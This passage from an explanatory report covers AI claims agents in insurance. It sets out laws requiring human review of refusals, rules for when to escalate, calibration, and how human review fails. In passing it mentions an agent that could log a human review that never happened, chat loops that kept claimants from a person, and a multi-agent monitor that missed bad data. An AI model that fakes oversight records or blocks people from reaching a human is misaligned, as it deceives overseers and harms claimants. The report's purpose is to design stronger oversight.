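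The table adds four of the laws that states passed in 2026. It draws on PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* and Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026*.

| Law | Takes effect | Decisions it covers | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington SB 5395 | 11 June 2026 | Denial of prior authorization for medical necessity | A licensed professional evaluates the patient's history, the provider's recommendation and individual circumstances |
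| Iowa HF 2635 | 1 July 2026 | Denying, delaying or downgrading a prior authorization request | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer makes the final decision |
| Georgia SB 444 | 1 January 2027 | Coverage decisions for healthcare services | Take part in the decision, which may not rest solely on AI or other software |
| Illinois SB 3114 | 2028 | Downcoding, where the insurer pays a claim as a cheaper procedure | Make or review every downcoding decision against the current coding guidelines |

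A ban on AI as the "sole basis" is the weakest wording, because a reviewer who glances at a recommendation and presses a button can argue that the decision also rested on human judgement. Washington's law is harder to satisfy with so brief a review because it names the evidence the reviewer must evaluate. The California and Iowa laws also cover delays. The Illinois law covers a kind of partial payment, though it exempts workers' compensation and employers' self-insured plans.

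States also differ in the records and notices they require. Iowa requires a written explanation that names the criteria behind a denial, and Washington requires periodic accuracy reviews of AI systems. Utah's SB 319, which takes effect in January 2027, requires insurers to disclose their use of AI to the state, providers and patients, and to publish approval and denial statistics. The Louisiana bill *SB NO. 246* would require each denial notice to state whether the insurer used AI in the decision. Such a notice gives the patient a reason to ask questions, but it does not show whether a person considered the case properly. Florida's proposed record of who decided, when and on what basis would be better evidence.

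### Home and motor claims, and federal pre-emption

None of these health laws would apply to the damp wall claim. In New Jersey, Assembly Bill 5494 would bar home, motor and flood insurers from using AI to make the final decision to deny a claim, with a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, according to CollisionWeek's *New Jersey Bill Would Bar Insurers from Using AI* (2026). Assemblyman Chris Tully introduced the bill on 14 September 2026. When CollisionWeek reported on it two days later, he was its only sponsor and it had only been referred to a committee. Because the bill covers only final denials, it might not stop an agent from making partial payments. No state appears to have enacted a comparable law for property and casualty claims in 2026.

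Federal politicians have tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute.

Cassel argued that the order would not block her bill, because the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945 leaves insurance regulation to the states. Under that act, a federal law overrides a state's insurance regulation only if it specifically relates to insurance. A general moratorium on state AI laws might therefore leave insurance rules in place, though Congress could name insurance explicitly. According to Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance*, the competing proposals in Congress are unlikely to advance in the near term. Insurers should therefore design for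 current state laws.

### What American insurance examiners look for

State insurance regulators coordinate through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which published a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. The bulletin covers every line of insurance and does not require a person to make each refusal. Its premise is that existing laws on unfair trade and claims practices apply whether a person or a machine makes the decision. It expects each insurer to have a written programme for governing AI, with testing, vendor oversight and documents that a regulator can request. The controls should match the risk to consumers, which is judged partly by how much humans are involved in the final decision. The bulletin takes effect only in states that adopt it, and Mondaq reports that roughly half have.

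The NAIC has developed a set of questions that examiners can use to check what insurers do in practice. First called the AI Systems Evaluation Tool, it is now the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* explains that the new name should reduce confusion, since the document is not a certification, a rating system or a law. Examiners can use its optional exhibits to ask about an insurer's AI uses, its governance, its high-risk models and their data. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026, covering property and casualty, life and health insurers, and the NAIC used the states' feedback in the version it released for comment on 31 August.

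Version 7.0 followed in November. According to Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026), it includes guidance on human review, especially for agentic AI. Examiners should consider whether reviewers:

- have real authority to reverse, modify or escalate a decision, and whether documented overrides actually occur;
- have the experience and qualifications to evaluate the AI tool's performance;
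- work within a process that supports effective oversight, as measures such as override and escalation rates can show.

Florida's bill would have created evidence about each refusal, while these questions are about the whole review process. An insurer needs both kinds of evidence, because a complete record for one claim can't show that reviewers accept every recommendation they receive. But the override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If reviewers change two decisions in 1,000, the agent may be very accurate, or the reviewers may not be reading the files.

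The supplement has gaps that matter for claims agents. Version 7.0 lets regulators exclude rule-based systems and fixed formulas, so an examiner might never look at code that denies claims on lapsed policies. It also drops a separate question about agentic AI from the exhibit on high-risk models. However, it pairs questions with requests for supporting documents, so an insurer may have to produce its override logs as well as describe them.

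The NAIC working group planned to present version 7.0 for adoption at a meeting in Texas on 14–17 November 2026. Its adoption is unconfirmed, so insurers should treat the text as a draft. California's insurance department is still gathering views through a survey and a public workshop on 15 December, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards*.

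### The AI Act and EIOPA's Opinion

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on the high-risk uses it lists. For private insurers, the list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. It does not include claims handling as such, although some vendors tell insurers that claims automation is high-risk. The duties for listed uses include human oversight and record-keeping. They start on 2 December 2027, after a postponement in 2026.

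A claims system can still fall under another entry on the list. Software that infers emotions or intentions from a claimant's face or voice counts as emotion recognition. This would probably include the analysis of "non-verbal cues" that Lemonade described in its 2021 tweet. A tool that reads health claims could count as pricing if its results are also used to set premiums. Whatever its risk class, a claims chatbot has to make clear to customers that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.

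For most claims agents, the more relevant text is EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management*, published in August 2025. It covers insurance AI that the EU AI Act neither bans nor classes as high-risk. EIOPA addressed it to national supervisors to explain how existing insurance law applies, so it creates no separate right for claimants. It applies to all lines of insurance and does not require a person to make any particular decision.

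Under the Opinion, an insurer first assesses how much harm a system could do, then chooses controls in proportion. The assessment considers, for example, how many customers the system affects, how sensitive the data is and how independently the system acts. An agent that requests photographs of spoiled food needs fewer controls than one that recommends refusing to pay AUD 9,000. The second agent's controls would include a written procedure for escalating cases, training for the staff who oversee it, records that allow someone to trace a result, and a way for customers to complain and obtain redress. A supervisor could reasonably ask to see the escalation procedure before asking how accurate the model is.

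### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) comes closer to requiring a human decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The rule applies to every line of insurance when the claimant is an individual. Refusing to pay for the wall would almost certainly have such an effect, because it determines what the household can claim under its contract, but a single request for photographs probably would not.

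An insurer may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the claimant, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the claimant gives explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the insurer must at least let the claimant obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data and other sensitive data.

An insurer might argue that automatic decisions are necessary because it can't handle thousands of storm claims promptly without them. In their guidance, European data protection authorities interpret the exception narrowly, so that automation is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work. The insurer's argument is stronger for paying claims than for refusing them, since an agent that pays the simple claims leaves staff free to examine the refusals.

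German law explicitly distinguishes automated approvals from automated refusals. Section 37 of the Federal Data Protection Act allows an automated decision under an insurance contract if the insurer grants the claimant's request. It allows automated refusals much more narrowly, mainly where the insurer applies binding fee schedules for medical treatment. If a decision under those schedules doesn't grant the request in full, the insurer must tell the claimant about the right to human intervention when it sends the decision. An insurer could therefore rely on Section 37 to automatically pay a home claim in Munich in full, but not to refuse it.

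The EU's Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA scored a woman's likelihood of repaying, and a lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had reached the score, but it would not disclose how it weighted the data. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

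The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The judges reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the agency could deny having made a decision, and the lender would not know how the score worked. They also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

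If an insurer buys fraud scores from a vendor and its staff refuse 98 of every 100 claims that score above 80, a court could treat the score as the decision, even though a person signed each letter. When the insurer's own agent makes the recommendation, the question is whether the reviewer really takes part in the decision. The authorities' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome. The insurer would also need evidence that reviewers consider other facts and sometimes depart from the recommendation.

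The record must also support an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the same court held that a person can demand an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that a company actually applied to their data. A formula alone is not enough. For the damp wall, the insurer would have to explain which information about the household led to the finding of seepage and how it affected the result.

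### The United Kingdom's change of default

British law followed the same Article 22 until the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it in February 2026. A company may now make significant decisions about individuals automatically in most cases if it has a lawful basis for using the data and applies safeguards. It must tell the person about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter restrictions still apply to decisions that use health data or other sensitive categories of data.

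A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in making it, so a nominal signature doesn't exempt it from the rules. To judge this, a company must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics.

In Manchester, an agent could refuse the wall claim without a human decision if the insurer had these safeguards. It would have less freedom with a travel claim that depended on the customer's medical records. Insurance conduct rules still require the insurer to handle claims fairly and not reject them unreasonably, so a wrong refusal can break those rules even if automating the decision was lawful.

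### A person before the refusal, or a review on request

The two legal models leave different errors uncorrected. Suppose an agent proposes 60 refusals, of which 12 are wrong. Under Florida's approach, a person reviews all 60 before any letter goes out. Under the British approach, the agent sends the letters and a person reviews only the cases that claimants contest. The number of wrong refusals left standing is:

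person first = wrong refusals × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

review on request = wrong refusals × (1 − share contested × share corrected on review)

If reviewers catch half of the twelve wrong refusals beforehand, six remain. If there is no prior review, but a quarter of the wrongly refused claimants appeal and a careful second review corrects 80% of their cases, between nine and ten remain. These rates are invented. With the same appeal rates, compulsory review leaves more wrong refusals than appeals do if the first reviewers catch fewer than one error in five (0.25 × 0.80). If claimants could also appeal the reviewers' decisions, about five wrong refusals would remain, assuming the same rates apply.

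When the law requires a person to decide first, the insurer has to block every path by which the agent could refuse or underpay a claim without that decision. The reviewer needs the original evidence and enough time to analyse it. The software should take the reviewer's identity and the time of the decision from the login system, because an agent that fills in those fields could record a review that never took place. If no reviewer is available, the refusal waits while the legal deadlines for handling the claim continue to run. The insurer therefore has to work out how many claims its reviewers can handle before it decides how many the agent may prepare.

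A right to review on request needs less staff time at first but more work on the refusal letter and the steps after it. The insurer has to tell the household that software refused the claim, why, and how to reach a person who can reverse the decision. A chat that keeps looping, like those Dimension Labs found at Lemonade, would defeat the right. The insurer also has to keep the documents, policy version and agent output as they were on the day of the refusal, or the reviewer may judge a different file. Sampling uncontested refusals also matters more when review happens only on request.

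An insurer that works in several countries could set these rules separately for each jurisdiction, line of insurance and type of decision. That saves review time where the law permits automatic refusals, but a wrong country code could send a German claim through the British process. If a person instead decides every refusal in every country, and every claimant can contest the result, the insurer avoids that mistake but has to do more reviews.

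## When the agent must hand a claim to a person

Where the law requires a person to decide, the insurer can write that rule into the protocol. For every other decision, it has to choose its own escalation triggers. It needs enough triggers to catch wrong decisions, but not so many that staff repeat work the agent did correctly. Forrester's *Agentic AI In Insurance*, an opinion piece from a research and advisory firm, advises insurers to build escalation triggers and confidence thresholds into an agent before it goes live, but gives no method for setting them.

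### The triggers

| Trigger | Example in the storm claim | How the software detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount above the limit | AUD 9,000 for the wall | Code compares the amount with the limit |
| Injury | A child slipped on the wet floor | A question on the claim form |
| Suspected fraud | Another household has sent the same freezer photograph | Image matching or a fraud score |
| Proposed adverse decision | The agent proposes to refuse the wall | Code sends every proposed refusal or reduction to a person |
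| Measured uncertainty | The estimated chance of error is above a threshold | A score that the insurer has tested on past claims |
| Disagreement between checks | The agent finds storm damage and a second model finds seepage | Code compares the two answers |
| Missing or conflicting evidence | The plumber describes old damp, but last month's photograph shows a dry wall | A list of required documents, and a comparison of facts across them |
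| Repeated tool failure | The outage lookup fails twice | Code counts the failures |
| The claimant's request, distress or vulnerability | "Can I speak to someone? My husband is on oxygen." | A button, a phone number, or the claimant's own words |

Any one trigger should be enough to send a claim to a person. If the software combines the triggers into a single risk score, a clear photograph and a long-standing policy can outweigh a missing plumber's report, and nobody looks for the report.

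Code can count tool failures, check an amount or register a pressed button without the language model, so these triggers can be hard stops. Other triggers, such as injuries, depend partly on how well the model reads the file, so the claim form should ask about injuries directly.

Most of the triggers are signs that a mistake is more likely than usual, as when two documents conflict, or that it would do more harm, as when someone is hurt. An insurer can weigh the likelihood and the harm against the cost of a review.

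### The cost rule

Let *p* be the chance that the agent is wrong, *L* the cost of that error, *r* the cost of a review, and *q* the share of errors that the reviewer misses. The expected costs are:

```
agent acts alone:   p × L
person reviews:     r + q × p × L

Escalate when  p × L > r + q × p × L,
that is, when  p > r / ((1 − q) × L)
```

Suppose a review costs AUD 12 and the reviewer catches four in five errors. If the agent proposes to pay AUD 400 for spoiled food, the insurer should escalate when the chance of error exceeds 12 / (0.8 × 400), or 3.75%. If the agent proposes to deny a claim and the insurer puts the cost of a wrongful denial at AUD 3,000, the threshold falls to 0.5%.

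| Decision | Threshold if the reviewer misses 20% of errors | Threshold if the reviewer misses 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken payment, *L* = AUD 400 | 3.75% | 15% |
| Wrongful denial, *L* = AUD 3,000 | 0.5% | 2% |

Escalation is worth less when review is weak, as the last column shows. A reviewer who accepts nearly everything, perhaps out of automation bias, still costs AUD 12 a claim but prevents few losses. The higher threshold is therefore a reason to improve the review before giving the agent more freedom.

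The formula also assumes that reviewers never overturn a correct decision. If they wrongly refuse one valid food claim in 100, each review of a correct payment adds an expected cost of AUD 30 (0.01 × 3,000), which is more than the review itself costs. The threshold for payments then rises from 3.75% to 12%.

*L* is the hardest number to choose. An insurer that counts only its own money would put the cost of wrongly refusing an AUD 400 claim below zero, since it keeps the AUD 400 and most households never appeal. Under the rule, it would then never review a refusal. The AUD 3,000 figure also includes the household's loss, distress and time, and no accounting system can supply it. Choosing it is a value judgement about how much harm to a claimant the insurer will accept to avoid a review, so senior management should make that judgement openly and record the reasons.

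With any reasonable value, the rule sends almost all of the agent's refusals to a person. The best model in *InsClaimBench* was wrong on about 20% of decisions about whether to pay, which is 40 times the threshold of 0.5%. Even if an agent made no mistakes, an insurer would have to see about 600 refusals before it could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.5%, compared with about 80 payments for the 3.75% threshold.

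### From Chow's rule to learning to defer

*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of systems that may decline to answer, traces the rule to work by Chow published in 1970. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) presents Chow's rule, a system answers only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost of declining as a fraction of the cost of an error. Applying the rule requires knowing only whether the probability is above that threshold, not its exact value. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of declining vary by case, which suits claims because a damp wall takes longer to review than a list of spoiled food.

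*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies the same rule to agents built on language models. It treats the human answer as correct, so *q* is zero, which would make the thresholds in the example 3% and 0.4%.

Later work on "learning to defer" drops the assumption of a perfect reviewer. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, use examples of an expert's decisions to train a system both to answer cases and to choose when to pass them to that expert. If claims handlers are also poor at telling seepage from storm damage, such a system would learn that sending them the wall claim achieves little. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extends the method to several experts with different costs, so a system could choose between a desk handler at AUD 12 and a building assessor at AUD 300. The training data is hard to get for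 claims because the insurer needs to know what each reviewer decided and whether each decision was right.

### Calibration, and how many claims to automate

The cost rule works only if the estimate of *p* is sound. A system is calibrated if its stated probabilities match what happens, so that it is right on about 90 of every 100 claims it marks "90% sure". Calibration on average isn't enough. In the tests by DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to the true 78%, but the estimate was as much as 38 percentage points too low on some loan decisions and as much as 27 too high on some moderation decisions.

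The score must also separate right decisions from wrong ones. An agent that reports 78% confidence on every claim and is right on 78% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it gives the insurer no way to choose which claims to review. Researchers measure this separation with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right decision gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

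With a useful score, the insurer can lower the error rate among automated claims by automating fewer of them. In this invented example, the insurer sorts 1,000 proposed food payments into three groups, applies the costs above, and assumes a reviewer misses 20% of errors.

| Agent's score | Claims | Wrong | Cost without review | Cost with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 600 | 6 (1%) | AUD 2,400 | AUD 7,680 |
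| Middle | 300 | 12 (4%) | AUD 4,800 | AUD 4,560 |
| Low | 100 | 15 (15%) | AUD 6,000 | AUD 2,400 |

If the agent pays all 1,000 claims, 3.3% of the payments are wrong. Paying only the high group lowers the error rate to 1% but leaves 400 claims for a person to review. An insurer that looked only at the average would review nothing, because 3.3% is below the 3.75% threshold, and would miss out on the AUD 3,840 that reviewing the middle and low groups would save.

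Two agents with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Two of the systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time. For agent and reviewers together to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's. Most of the team works for Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation, and the study covered hospital audits rather than insurance claims. Still, an insurer that compares vendors on accuracy alone could choose the agent that needs a third more human review.

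Setting a safe threshold also takes labelled cases, meaning past claims whose right answer has been established. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a model grades other models' answers and passes doubtful cases to a stronger model. It typically escalated 32% of its work when the threshold was set with 96 labelled cases. With 384, it escalated 13%, and the measured risk also fell. An insurer should collect labels separately for each line of business, because accuracy differs between them. One model in *InsClaimBench* made the right payment decision on 86.80% of motor claims but only 69.91% of medical ones.

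### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction limits errors even if the model's probabilities are unreliable. Suppose an insurer has 199 past claims with known correct decisions. It scores each claim as 1 minus the probability the agent gave to the correct decision, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and takes the 190th (200 × 0.95) as its cut-off.

For a new claim, the software keeps every decision that scores no higher than the cut-off. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85. If the agent rates a claim 97% "pay" and 3% "refuse", the software keeps only "pay", so the agent can act. If the agent rates it 70% "pay" and 30% "refuse", the software keeps both decisions, so the claim goes to a person. On average, the decisions the software keeps will include the correct one for at least 95% of new claims.

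The error rate among the automated decisions can still exceed 5%. When both decisions are kept for a claim, one of them is always right, so all the errors fall among the claims that the agent handles alone. If those are 40% of the total, up to 12.5% of them could be wrong (5% ÷ 40%). *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this problem and a remedy, which is to calculate the cut-off only from past cases that would have passed the same selection. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) directly targets the error rate among the answers that a system accepts, which is the figure an insurer needs.

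The guarantee also assumes that new claims resemble the old ones, as if they had all been shuffled together. A storm in a new region, a revised policy wording or an updated model breaks that assumption. Other agents can break it too. According to *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), the guarantee can fail when developers calibrate a model alone and then deploy it where it reads other agents' answers, even if the case itself hasn't changed. An insurer with seven agents on a claim should therefore calibrate the whole chain of agents.

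Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only to the average. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses the method to decide when a group of models should escalate, warns that it doesn't guarantee safety for single cases or subgroups. The overall rate could be 95% while the rate for households that send handwritten letters is much lower. Insurers have some experience with the mathematics. Hong (2025), in *Conformal prediction of future insurance claims in the regression problem*, used it to predict claim amounts for solvency purposes, but setting aside capital doesn't involve refusing anyone's claim.

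### Do language models know when they are wrong?

The easiest way to estimate *p* is to ask the agent how sure it is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three leading models on 100 programming tasks. When reviewing finished work, agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex predicted success 73% of the time, but the true rate was 35%. The figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

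An insurer that knows the outcomes of past cases can correct overconfidence statistically. For GPT-5.2-Codex, such a correction almost eliminated the calibration error, but it could not make the scores more informative, and their AUROC was only 0.58.

The most encouraging result comes from *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues, 2026), in which a model extracted facts such as injury severity from workers' compensation files and gave a confidence score for each. Experts agreed with more than 95% of the extractions that scored above 0.85 and about 85% of those between 0.70 and 0.85. But the test covered only 20 synthetic claims, and the two reviewers, both pharmacists, could see the model's answers when they rated them, which may have made them more likely to agree. The test also measured only extraction, which is easier than deciding a claim.

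Other possible signals are token probabilities, the likelihood that the model gives to each piece of text it writes, and agreement across repeated runs. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that earlier studies disagree on whether stated confidence or token probability is better, and that the ranking can change with the method of measurement even when the answers are identical. Repeated runs can agree on a wrong answer, because if a scanned invoice shows the wrong amount, the model may read that same amount every time.

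A model's stated confidence can be less reliable on unfamiliar cases. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combined several runs by taking the majority answer and the average confidence behind it. The calibration error was 17.62 points on familiar material and 30.53 on unfamiliar material. Extra training reduced these errors to 9.67 and 18.19, so the gap narrowed but remained.

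Training on outcomes can help small models too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small agent on whether its attempts at text games and simulated shopping eventually succeeded. The AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. However, a formula that used only the number of steps so far and the length of the output did better in two of the three environments. Insurers should try simple signals, such as the number of documents or tool calls, before adopting an elaborate confidence score.

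*Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) found that a model's internal activity predicted success more accurately than its text did. But an insurer that rents a model through a vendor may not have access to that activity.

The insurer can instead estimate *p* from its own reviewed claims. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) does this for cancer treatment histories, basing confidence on what physicians decided in similar cases. In a simulation, this method reached a 5% error rate with 28% less review than using the model's stated confidence and 46% less than random review. For the damp wall, the insurer would look up how often reviewers had accepted the agent's proposals on claims with a similar plumber's letter. The estimate is only as reliable as the reviewers' decisions,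 and a rare kind of claim may have too few past cases to make one.

### Leaving the decision to the agent

Instead of using a score, an insurer could tell the agent to escalate whenever it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju found that the threshold for acting rather than escalating varied widely across eight models. GPT-5-mini tended to act once it had evidence that it was about 53% likely to be right, while the smaller GPT-5-nano tended to act only at about 91%. Neither a model's size nor its developer predicted its threshold, so replacing one model with another can change the number of escalations even if the prompt stays the same.

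Telling a model what errors cost helps somewhat. Telling the small model Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer cost four times as much as an escalation raised its share of correct escalation choices only from 62.0% to 63.9%, but adding extended reasoning raised it to 78.8%. A specially trained version made almost perfect choices when the prompt included the expected accuracy, and got about 84% right without it. Ordinary code can perfectly compare the expected cost of an error with the cost of escalating, so there is little reason to give that step to a model, and the insurer's effort is better spent on estimating the accuracy.

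Agents are also poor at noticing that they lack information. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 300 programming and database tasks with essential facts removed or obscured, and gives them a tool for asking a person. About 42% of the 1,131 gaps were missing facts, 36% were ambiguous requests and 22% were contradictions. Four leading models solved 86% to 91% of the database tasks within three attempts when they had all the facts. When they had to ask for the missing facts, they solved only 5% to 39%, and most of the failures came from guessing instead of asking.

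An agent asked at the start whether it has everything it needs can miss gaps that it would find while working. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks while working, but only 11% when it could read just the task description. In claims, the check for missing evidence should run again before any payment or proposed refusal, against a list of required documents that the agent cannot edit. Trinh and colleagues work for Scale AI, and developers have since released newer models, so an insurer should repeat the test on the model it uses.

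Agents can hide conflicts between documents as well. The system by Lieberthal and colleagues resolves them with fixed weights, such as 0.95 for a medical provider's letter and 0.45 for a phone transcript. This is reasonable for estimating reserves. In the storm claim, though, it would let the plumber's letter override what the household said on the phone. A person should examine that contradiction. Agents can also mishandle new evidence. In *InsClaimBench*, models that had correctly judged eligibility, cause or cover failed to revise the judgement correctly in 28.57% to 39.98% of cases where one changed fact should have reversed it. The insurer therefore has good reason to escalate if the household sends a new photograph after the agent has reached its view.

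### When two checks agree and both are wrong

Comparing a second model's answer with the first doesn't require either model to judge itself. Disagreement is a good reason to escalate, but agreement is weak evidence that a decision is right. In the programming tests by Kaddour and colleagues, three models predicted before work began whether each task would succeed. All three agreed on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

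In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigated 60 cases that a conventional classifier had already scored, and got 39 right. The researchers then tried escalating any case in which the agent contradicted a clear verdict from the classifier. This rule escalated only two cases, both agent errors, and missed the other 19 errors. Checking a claim against different evidence, such as the network operator's outage record, is more useful than having another model read the same file.

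Custers and Aslansefat (2026), in *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks*, monitor the whole chain of agents instead. Their system is for risk modelling, which insurers use to set premiums, and hasn't been applied to claims. A central hub coordinates four agents that prepare data, build a model, review the work and explain it. The monitor works in three steps:

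1. It averages the token probabilities in each agent's output.
2. It converts the average into an estimated chance that the agent completed its task, using earlier validation runs.
3. It feeds the estimates into a Bayesian network, a diagram of how each step's success depends on earlier steps, to calculate the chance that the whole job succeeded.

The network shows how doubt accumulates across a workflow. In one example, most steps had a certainty of around 80%, but the whole workflow had only 55%. The result also fell from 87.1% at the safest setting for randomness in the agents' output to 42.8% at the riskiest.

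The monitor did much worse at detecting bad data. Custers and Aslansefat ran the system with three small language models on 20 datasets they had altered, some with missing values or false labels. With Llama 2, the monitor's average score was 0.7345 on the original data and 0.7342 on the altered data. Llama 3.1's score rose slightly, from 0.5506 to 0.5573, and Qwen2.5's fell from 0.6012 to 0.5833. Llama 2 had the highest scores but detected only 45% of the problems, while Qwen2.5 detected 90%. A threshold on this score would have sent a person the work of the models that detected more problems and let Llama 2 continue. The monitor measures how fluently the agents write, so it is of little help when the plumber's letter itself is wrong.

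### The claimant's route to a person

A claimant who asks for a person should get one, whatever these scores are. The household may know something that isn't in the file, even if the agent is sure of its answer. The agent also shouldn't control whether the claimant reaches a person, as the Lemonade chats that ended without one illustrate. Every message and letter can carry a button and a phone number that work through ordinary code. Once the claimant uses either, the code should stop the agent from deciding anything further on the claim, put the claim in a named person's queue and tell the household when to expect a reply.

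The agent shouldn't ask claimants to justify a request for a person or offer them "one more thing to try". The insurer also needs to keep these requests out of its fraud score, or honest people will be penalized for asking.

Distress and vulnerability are harder to detect. The cost rule explains why they matter even when the agent is probably right. If damp threatens the health of a man on oxygen, the insurer might put the cost of a wrongful delay at AUD 10,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.15%. The software can't usefully estimate *p* at that level, so a mention of illness, bereavement or an uninhabitable home should send the claim to a person straight away.

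It is simpler to ask everyone, "Is there anything that makes this claim urgent or difficult for you?" than to use software that infers distress from a voice, which will make mistakes and may count as high-risk emotion recognition in the EU. The agent can also look for such statements in messages, but only to add escalations. Some people will say yes just to skip the queue, and the insurer has to accept that, since the alternative is to make people prove that they are ill. The insurer can limit queue-jumping by having the first staff member who answers decide how urgent the claim is.

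### Claims just below the threshold

People can learn an escalation threshold by trial and error, from a repairer who handles many claims, or from the insurer's publicity. Allianz has announced that Nemo's limit is AUD 500. This gives a claimant with AUD 300 of spoiled food a reason to claim AUD 490, and someone with an AUD 900 loss may split it into two claims. An insurer can detect this by comparing how many claims fall between AUD 450 and AUD 500 before and after launch. Applying the limit to each household's total for a storm prevents splitting.

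Keeping the threshold secret helps only until someone works it out. Random escalation works even if everybody knows about it, because no claim is certain to avoid review. Let *s* be the share of claims that the insurer reviews at random, *d* the share of false claims that a reviewer recognises, *G* the payment and *F* what the claimant loses if caught, such as their cover. A false claim stops being worthwhile on average when:

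s > G / (d × (G + F))

If a false claim pays AUD 490, a claimant who is caught loses AUD 4,000 and a reviewer recognises 80% of false claims, the insurer has to review about 14% of claims. With 400 food claims a day, that is 56 reviews at a cost of AUD 672. If the claimant risks only the payment itself, *F* is zero and no rate of review is high enough. False claims may be hard to recognise once the food is in the bin, and a reviewer who recognises only 20% of them would have to see about 55% of all claims. Random escalation is therefore worth little unless the review can detect false claims, for example through a call to ask what was in the freezer.

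Ordinary code should make the random draw for human review once per household and storm, so that resubmitting a claim doesn't give the claimant another chance to avoid review. The insurer can select a larger share of the claims just below the limit if its reviewers have time. It should not imply that it suspects the people selected, because most of them will be honest. The insurer can also use these claims as part of the sample for measuring the agent's error rate, provided it records each claim's chance of selection.

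## How human review works and how it fails

Escalating a claim helps only if the reviewer catches errors that the agent missed. That depends on what reviewers see, when they see it, how long they have, and what happens to them if they disagree with the agent.

### The handover file

Suppose the agent proposes to refuse the AUD 9,000 wall claim, and the software sends the claim to a claims handler. The handover file might look like this invented example.

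| Part of the file | In the storm claim | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Question to decide | Did the storm, gradual seepage or both damage the wall, and how much of the AUD 9,000 is due to each? | Standard wording for this type of dispute |
| Source documents | Plumber's letter, repair quote, all photographs with dates, weather record, recording of the first call | Claims system, as originally received |
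| Policy wording | The version in force on the night of the storm, with the storm clause, seepage exclusion and definitions in full | Policy database, searched by date of loss |
| What the agent did | Read the letter, checked the weather record, asked once for photographs | Log of tool calls |
| What it could not establish | When the stain first appeared, and whether the plumber opened the wall | Agent's own list, plus any gaps in the required evidence |
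| Actions already taken | Paid AUD 400 for the food; told the household that a person would review the wall | Payment and message logs |
| Deadline | Decision due on 14 March; the household says the damp is affecting someone's breathing | Code, from the date of notice; the household's messages |
| Options open | Pay in full, pay for the storm damage only, send a building assessor for AUD 300, ask for evidence, refuse | Standard list for this type of claim |

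Reviewers shouldn't be asked "Do you approve this refusal?", because that question invites them to look for reasons to say yes. They also need more options than approve and reject. If a claim depends on how old the damp in a property is, for example, the reviewer will have to guess unless they can send an assessor to find out.

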